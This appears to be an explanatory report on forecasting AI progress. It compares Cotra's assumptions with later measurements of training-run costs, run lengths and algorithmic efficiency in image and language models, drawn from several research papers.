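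He took the slow growth among the largest systems as a sign that spending was levelling off sooner than Cotra had expected. In his adjusted forecast, the largest run reached her ceiling of 1% of American GDP in 2040, while extending the faster trend without adjustment gave 2032. As with training compute, the slow trend was due in large part to AlphaGo Zero. He put its cost at $1.5 million, a record that stood for about four years.

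### The 2024 study

For the 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues selected models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by training compute at the time. They collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

| What they measured | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
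| The same, without models trained on Google's TPUs | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |
| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x |

Costs based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average, but a constant factor of two doesn't change the growth rate. The choice of TPU prices mattered more, because the team had to guess what TPUs cost. For the fourth generation, the team used about $5,200, the geometric mean of a $2,200 manufacturing cost and a $12,100 price for an equivalent GPU.

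On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of the amortized cost of a final training run, other server components for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%. The team also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of that cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%.

The staff figures are rough. For most of the models, the team assumed that a typical contributor listed on a paper had spent 20% of their time on the project. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share partly because its paper lists 941 people. To include experiments and failed runs, the team assumed that development took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. This adjustment brought GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million.

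If training costs grow 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a single run will cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

### What whole companies spend

An AI company spends much more on compute in total than on a single training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's was growing 3x. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

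These budgets also pay for serving customers and for research that never leads to a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of all the models it released. That ten-to-one ratio is at the top of the range Cotra assumed for a whole project, even though it leaves out staff costs. The ratio comes from one company in one year, so it can't be used to convert OpenAI's 2026 budget into the cost of its largest run.

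### The billion-dollar forecast

Cotra lowered her $1 billion forecast in 2022. Cottier's 2023 trend implied only about $60 million by the start of 2025, though after adjusting for likely errors he guessed $380 million, with a range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in the tournament Hadshar analysed also expected far less spending than Cotra did.

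OpenAI spent $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, which suggests that no single run reached $1 billion. Grok 4, from July 2025, also allows a rough estimate. Its 5e26 FLOP would have taken 350 million chip-hours, or 40,000 chip-years, on H100s at 40% utilization. Using the 2024 study's ratios, a $30,000 chip costs about $60,000 including its share of the servers and networking. The run would have used up about $780 million of the chips' value if they were new, or about $410 million if they were two years old. Electricity might add a tenth.

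Cotra's forecast was too high, but probably by less than a factor of three, even allowing for inflation since 2020. Astral Codex Ten calls her "pretty close" on spending, which seems fair for a forecast of a thousandfold increase in five years. Grok 4 also seems to have cost somewhat more than the 2.4x trend's figure for that date, about $310 million. A $1 billion run by the start of 2027 is plausible given these numbers, but they aren't enough to confirm that one has happened.

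Her forecast that spending on the largest run would grow only 1.4x a year after 2025 is harder to check. Company budgets have grown much faster, but they don't measure spending on a single run. They may also be getting harder to finance. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

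### How long a run is worth continuing

Cotra's formula has no separate term for how long training lasts. It prices computation by the FLOP, so a run that takes twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. But a company with a fixed number of chips can get more compute by running them for longer, without buying more.

There is a limit to how far this is worth taking. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late gives access to better hardware. If FLOP/s per dollar is H₀ today and grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T delivers:

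**FLOP per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

If a training run has a fixed end date, delaying its start by a short time d improves the hardware by a fraction g × d, where g is the yearly growth rate of price-performance, but shortens the run by a fraction d ÷ (the run's length). The two effects cancel when the run lasts 1/g, so this is the best length. GPU price-performance had been doubling every 2.46 years, so g is 0.28 per year and the best length is 3.6 years.

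Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a developer largely settles on a method when the run begins. Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's measurement of algorithmic progress in image classifiers, which adds 0.54 to g and cuts the best run length to 1.2 years. With a deadline three years away, a developer who starts at once gets three years of training at today's efficiency. One who waits until 1.2 years before the deadline gets the equivalent of 5.3 years, and one who waits until the last three months gets 2.4.

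| What improves while the developer waits | Best length |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

A growing budget gives a company less reason to delay a training run if it can add chips after the run starts. Sevilla and colleagues added the last case in the table in May 2026.

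Real developers seldom have the fixed deadline that the analysis assumes. Sevilla and colleagues argued that if many laboratories start runs at different times, the largest model released in any quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. They also expected their limits to be too long in practice, because uncertainty about future progress discourages long commitments and hardware fails. Meta's engineers reported that they couldn't train OPT on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. Their analysis doesn't apply to a developer who rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity, because that developer can wait and then use many more chips for a short time.

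Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x) across 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest when they came out. It also recalculated the limit on run length set by improving hardware and algorithms. The limit fell from 1.2 years to 8.6 months when Epoch assumed algorithmic progress of 3x a year instead of the 1.7x that Sevilla and colleagues had used. On the current trend, the longest runs would reach the new limit around May 2027, though the interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Much of that uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, which could be from 2x to 6x a year.

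### Splitting the growth in training compute

Amortized cost already includes the length of a run, because a longer run uses up more of the hardware's value. To avoid counting duration twice, the calculation has to start from the purchase price of the cluster:

**training compute = purchase price × peak FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of training × utilization**

The example below starts with a 100-day run on $1 billion of hardware and applies the measured growth rates for three years, holding utilization constant.

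| Factor | First run | Growth per year | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of hardware | $1 billion | 2.5x | $15.6 billion |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 1.6e10 | 1.35x | 3.9e10 |
| Duration | 100 days | 1.4x | 274 days |
| Utilization | 40% | 1x | 40% |
| Training compute | 5.5e25 FLOP | 4.7x | 5.8e27 FLOP |

Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for 59% of the growth in training compute, duration for 22% and price-performance for 19%. Utilization rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 40% for Llama 3.1 four years later, which would contribute a factor of about 1.1 per year. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and utilization cannot exceed 100%.

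The total of 4.7x a year is within the measured growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year, but the rates come from different models and periods. Cottier and colleagues used a growth rate of 1.2x a year for training time, which would lower the total to about 4x. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, more than the 22% in this example.

By the third year, the run in the example lasts nine months, slightly longer than the 8.6-month limit. If runs stopped getting longer at that point, training compute would grow 3.4x a year. To keep it growing 4.7x a year, the company would have to increase its hardware spending 3.5x a year instead of 2.5x.

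## Algorithmic efficiency measured on image and language models

The last input on the affordability side of Cotra's model is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. The growth in training compute does not show this rate, which is harder to measure than prices or chip counts because newer AI models usually combine better methods with more compute and data, and researchers have to separate the effects of the three. Two studies of image classifiers and one of language models, published between 2020 and 2024, all found faster progress than Cotra had assumed.

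### Retraining image classifiers

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measures how many FLOP successive methods took to reach a fixed level of performance. Gains in accuracy are harder to compare, because going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five percentage points.

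Counting FLOP also excludes gains from cheaper and better-used hardware, which Cotra's formula already includes in FLOP per dollar. In DAWNBench, a public contest, the cost of training a classifier to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only about tenfold in four years.

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as their fixed level. Their version of AlexNet included the correct label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained open-source versions of later networks with nearly identical settings and recorded how many passes over the training images each one needed to match that accuracy. For the newest network, EfficientNet-b0, they got the figures from its developers.

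The number of training images was the same for every network, so the compute is proportional to the number of passes times the operations per image. These are the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

| Network | Year | Passes needed to match AlexNet | Operations per image | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3x |
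| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44x |

EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, calculated as (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39). Over the seven years, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7x a year. That trend depends on only six networks. Ten others set no record, and one of them, VGG-11, took more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although it eventually reached a higher accuracy.

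The result was sensitive to training details. After 30 passes through the training data, the standard settings sharply reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Many networks matched AlexNet on the next pass. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate gradually instead, the measured gain in efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. They also found that AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, that difference would lengthen the halving time by less than two months.

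Hernandez and Brown also made rough comparisons in other fields. The 2017 transformer matched a 2014 English-to-French translation system about a fifth of the way through its training, after 6.6e17 FLOP. The older system had taken 4.0e19 FLOP, 61 times as much. This implies that the compute needed halved every six months, though the estimate comes from a single pair of systems. Efficiency seemed to improve even faster in Go and the video game Dota 2, but those comparisons each covered a year or less and systems from a single company. Cotra's main source therefore included a much faster rate of improvement for language than its headline rate for images.

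They thought even 44-fold was probably too low. AlexNet's developers had tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while later networks were designed to go well beyond that. More importantly, the measurement starts with AlexNet, which had reached a level of accuracy no earlier system had. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to match it might have taken vastly more compute, but nobody had tried, so that gain doesn't appear in the data. On the other hand, the count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used in the automated search that found EfficientNet's design.

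### How Cotra adjusted the figure

Cotra also cited software for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem that Grace's survey covers too. On a set of 1,892 problems, with hardware held fixed, the time needed to find solutions halved every 13 months for 21 years. Hernandez and Brown, who took this example from earlier work, pointed out that the analyst ran a company selling such software and so had a reason to show rapid progress.

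Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. Her main reason, in a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, was that researchers can work directly on narrow benchmarks like these, but not on a transformative model, which nobody has trained.

She also thought a transformative model might need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. A method that halves the compute needed for one of them reduces the total by less than half. If vision took a third of the compute, for instance, halving it would reduce the total by a sixth.

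These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but Hernandez and Brown had argued that efficiency may improve fastest before anyone first achieves a capability, when a task that required too much compute becomes feasible with better methods. Transformative AI is still at that stage. Cotra's halving times describe only steady improvement, and she considered such breakthroughs separately. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

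She also varied the halving time by anchor, assuming 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, which has the lowest compute requirement, and two years for the medium and long neural-network anchors and the evolution anchor. She could not have inferred from the ImageNet data how the rate should vary between them.

### Estimating the rate from published results

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied ImageNet again in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They collected the accuracy, training compute and number of training images of 124 published models, without retraining any, and fitted a formula to estimate how much each factor had contributed.

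Erdil and Besiroglu were concerned that Hernandez and Brown's result depended on the level of performance chosen. An old method can reach an easy level with modestly more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. It might never reach a hard level with any amount of compute, and then the saving looks enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu showed this by estimating halving times for several levels of accuracy, which is the share of images for which the model's first guess is correct. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%.

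| Accuracy to match | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

To avoid choosing a level, they fitted a formula to all the models at once:

**accuracy ≈ S(C) × S(D)**

**C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)**

**D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(training images)**

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, C is effective compute, and D is effective data. Because the formula multiplies the curve for C by the curve for D, a shortage of either one limits accuracy. The terms that contain the year represent better methods, which raise C and D over time even if researchers use no more compute or data.

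The halving time is the number of years the year term takes to raise C by as much as doubling the compute would. It equals 0.69 × a₃ ÷ a₂, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The central estimates are 0.154 for a₃ and 0.159 for a₂, which give 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of the data and found an average halving time of 8.95 months, which means efficiency grew 2.5x a year. The 95% interval, 3.6 to 25.4 months, just includes the fastest halving time Cotra used, 24 months.

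Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why their rate was faster than Hernandez and Brown's. One was that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy level to match. This can't explain the whole difference, because they estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's, halved every 7.7 months, still twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

The other was that old models retrained on modern software benefit from later improvements in programming libraries, which makes progress since those models look smaller. This is less convincing when researchers count operations, because a faster library usually shortens a training run without changing how many operations it takes. It could matter for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from the time spent on a chip.

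The two studies also used different kinds of data. Hernandez and Brown trained every network in nearly the same way and stopped when it reached AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu used the best results each team published after tuning its model and training it fully. They also left out models designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold trend. Much of the difference could also be chance, since 16 months is well within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

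Erdil and Besiroglu then asked how much of the improvement in accuracy came from better methods. If one starts with AlexNet and switches to a later model's methods, compute and data one at a time, the gain from each depends on the order of the changes. New methods may add more accuracy if the extra compute is already there, or less if accuracy is already close to its limit. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged the gain from each factor over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

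| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | n/a |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs of models compared, algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the gain in accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the paper, rounds this to about 45% from algorithms, 45% from compute and 10% from data. The share from algorithms was smaller in comparisons between later models because researchers had begun to increase compute and data much more. The smaller share doesn't show that algorithmic progress slowed, since the formula assumes a constant rate of progress. There were too few early models to test any other assumption.

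### The same question for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models, which had by then become the largest AI systems. They gathered scores from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had all the information they needed. These date from 2012 to 2023 and cover more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. To keep a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each paper in the main analysis, which excluded about 50 more.

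Each model had been tested on at least one of three long-standing benchmarks, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. In each test, a model reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its loss, L, is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

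Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla, and added better methods to it:

**L = E + A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β**

**N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)**

**D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

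The other two lines describe algorithmic progress. N_eff, the effective parameters, is the number of parameters a model would need to perform as well using the methods of a reference year, and D_eff is the equivalent for data. Both grow exponentially with t, the number of years since the reference year, at rates g_N and g_D. If g_D were 0.69, a billion tokens used one year after the reference year would count as about two billion effective tokens.

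Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of g_N + g_D. The central estimates are 0.06 a year for parameters (g_N) and 0.90 for data (g_D), which sum to 0.96. This gives a halving time of 0.69 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. The published halving time is 8.4 months, the median over resamples of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that median, efficiency grew about 2.7x a year.

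These estimates seem to show that nearly all the progress came from better use of data, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu had found hardly any progress from that source. But neither g_N nor g_D is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. In resamples where one was high, the other was low, so the data could establish the combined rate but not how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text, since either would let a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

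"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Some versions let the exponents change over time or differ between tests. Combining the ten best versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Most versions, including the preferred one, left out E because the data could not determine it, but adding it back made little difference to the halving time.

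A simpler check was to find later models that matched an earlier model's loss and see how much less compute they used. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. As in image classification, the estimate depends heavily on the level of performance, and there were few suitable models to compare.

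Ho and colleagues also estimated the value of two advances. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Dividing compute better between model size and data, following the Chinchilla scaling law, reduced it by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with larger reductions for larger models. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, also titled *Algorithmic progress in language models*, equates this second advance to 8 to 16 months of progress.

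Part of the measured progress may come from changes in how people tested models. Newer models could often use more of the preceding text when predicting a token, which makes prediction easier. Ho and colleagues roughly calculated that the resulting yearly reduction in loss might be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They regarded the ability to handle longer text as partly an algorithmic advance, so removing the whole effect would subtract too much.

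### Why a faster rate came with a smaller share

Better algorithms accounted for a smaller share of progress in language models than in image classifiers, even though the estimated rate of algorithmic progress was slightly faster. Using Shapley values again, Ho and colleagues attributed 5% to 40% of the gains to algorithms and the rest to larger models and more data. Algorithms contributed 41% of the improvement between a 2012 language model and one from 2016. They contributed 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2, released a year later, because OpenAI had mostly made the model larger and trained it on more text.

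The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on how much compute grew as well as how much methods improved. Ho and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The product is a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Algorithms contributed 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 42%, slightly above the top of the Shapley range. The results differ because this calculation divides up the growth in effective compute, while the Shapley analysis divides up the reduction in prediction error.

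The 22,000-fold figure comes from assuming that the average rate held for the whole period. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near that large, and Ho and colleagues warned against treating the figure as an observation. A direct comparison would require a 2014 model trained with enormous amounts of compute, which nobody had built.

Cotra was forecasting how fast compute requirements would fall, so that rate matters more to a forecast like hers than the share of progress that came from algorithms. The low share for algorithms doesn't support her slow rate, because language models could have improved mostly through scale while requirements were still halving every eight months.

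### Ten years at each rate

| Source | Halving time | Growth in efficiency per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest | 3.5 years | 1.2x | 7x |
| Cotra, fastest | 2 years | 1.4x | 32x |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 1.7x | 180x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 9 months | 2.5x | 10,000x |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 8.4 months | 2.7x | 20,000x |

After ten years, the efficiency gain at Ho and colleagues' rate is about 600 times larger than at Cotra's fastest rate. She expected a dollar to buy only 16 times more computation after the same period. Even with a halving time of 14.3 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, compute requirements would fall about 340-fold in ten years, about ten times the reduction at Cotra's fastest rate.

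The uncertainty also compounds over time. At the fast end of the same interval, 4.5 months, ten years of progress would multiply efficiency by about 100 million. The data are good evidence that efficiency on these tests improved faster than Cotra assumed, but they leave the long-run gain uncertain by more than a few orders of magnitude.

The faster rates also make her limits on algorithmic progress more important. She assumed that efficiency would improve by at most about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short neural-network anchors, and about five for the evolution anchor. At 2.7x a year, progress would reach the lower limit in a little under five years and the higher one in about 12.

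None of the three studies tested Cotra's reason for choosing a slower rate. Predicting the next token in a Wikipedia article is a narrow, well-defined task, like image classification, so she could have lengthened these halving times too. Her factors of 1.5 to 2.6 would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to between 13 and 22 months, or growth of 1.5x to 1.9x a year. Every rate in that range is faster than the one she used. Her argument for adjusting the rate would also be weaker if a transformative system turned out to be a larger language model, because researchers would already be working on the right kind of system.

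The most recent models in these results are from 2023. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, so they left out improvements in fine-tuning and in getting a trained model to reason through a problem. They thought future progress could be slower if researchers had already found the easiest improvements, or faster if companies invested more in looking for new ones.

Later estimates are more contested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gain depends on scale and could be as small as 20-fold for models trained with very little compute, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead looks for models that match an earlier model's estimated capability with less training compute.

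## Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3x to 60x a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI. One year of progress at the highest rate equals nearly four years at the lowest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language models, guesses 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He admits that his answer might change from day to day.

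Better data would narrow this range, but only partly, because the studies don't all measure the same thing.

### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory was equally efficient at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that laboratories clearly differ in efficiency, and that this biases the estimate if a laboratory's efficiency affects how much data or compute it uses.

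The study in effect measured progress by how much extra data would improve a model as much as a year of better methods does. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. But a company with better methods might feel less need to collect data, in which case the regression understates the benefit of data and the estimate is too high.

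Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the error could be, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and invented differences in efficiency between models. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 0.45 a year, or annual growth of 1.6x.

| Correlation between efficiency and dataset size | Estimated rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.165 | 1.2x |
| None | 0.45 | 1.6x |
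| −0.5 | 0.93 | 2.5x |

The estimated rate ranges from 2.7 times too low to 2.1 times too high, though these numbers depend on how large Whitfill made the invented differences.

One comparison suggests that the 2024 study overstated progress. The exponent for how quickly loss falls as data increases is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the study's regression. If selection caused the whole discrepancy, the study overstated the rate of progress in using data about ninefold, and the correct rate would be 0.10 a year, or growth of 1.1x, instead of 0.90. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

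Efficiency differs greatly between laboratories. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated efficiency separately for each major developer. Microsoft was about 60 times more efficient than the average small developer, while DeepSeek was 2.3 times more efficient. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more effectively than one at the 10th. Developers of larger models also seemed to be less efficient, a pattern that would make progress look faster than it is, but that result was not statistically significant.

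### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but Epoch AI points out that their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate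 reductions. Including published estimates for components they couldn't test brought the total at this scale to only about 76-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two trend lines to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gave much larger gains.

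| Innovation | Estimated gain at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x |
| Dividing compute between model size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7x |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x |
| Total | 3,360x |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as compute grows. The total equals a 2.1x gain per year from 2012 to 2023 and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

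If this is right, a single yearly rate of progress can be misleading, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose a company increases its training compute each year but keeps using the same mixture-of-experts transformer, with no new algorithms. Compared with an LSTM trained to the same performance, its efficiency grows 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, its efficiency stays constant at 2x, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

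The extrapolation is the weak point of this argument because the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the trend lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Epoch AI gives the argument considerable weight but notes that AI capabilities also improved in a year when training compute grew little, an improvement that better data would explain more easily.

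*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive, which such small experiments cannot justify, but it identifies an important consequence. Forecasters usually multiply training compute by an algorithmic gain that depends only on the date, as Cotra did. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms help only once there is enough compute to use them, so a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress. Cotra's spreadsheet would not capture this effect, because lowering its spending forecast leaves its algorithmic forecast unchanged.

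### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Researchers also disagree about how to measure performance. A benchmark that was hard for the models of 2021 is usually too easy for those of 2025, and few models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

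**score = S(α × (C − D))**

S is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. A model's scores on two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, so a chain of such overlaps can connect models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

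To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, which are fairly close. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 3, it would predict 4% and 50%.

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index. To get from capability to efficiency, the paper uses a second formula:

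**C = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the capability gained from more compute when the methods stay the same, and b reflects the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of different sizes within a generation share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

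| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

The full range is 1x to 50x, largely because the calculation divides by k inside an exponential, which magnifies any error in k. The estimate of k depends on only twelve models, four from each Llama generation. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

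The choice of models to follow matters less. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9x a year. As a check, the researchers compared pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less compute. The median was about 10x a year, but individual pairs ranged from 2x to 400x.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates come from treating that last method as the main one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes matching an existing capability with less compute from reaching a new one. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was interested in the first because it affects how soon many more people could train a model that is dangerous today.

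Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Across the levels, the median fall in compute was 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, gave 57x.

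Estimates for individual score levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest was for a score of 45, where the starting point was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Leaving out this level cuts the weighted average from 57x to about 25x.

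As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies algorithmic progress of roughly 40x a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, and the extra text made it more expensive to run than the older one, which offset some of the saving in training.

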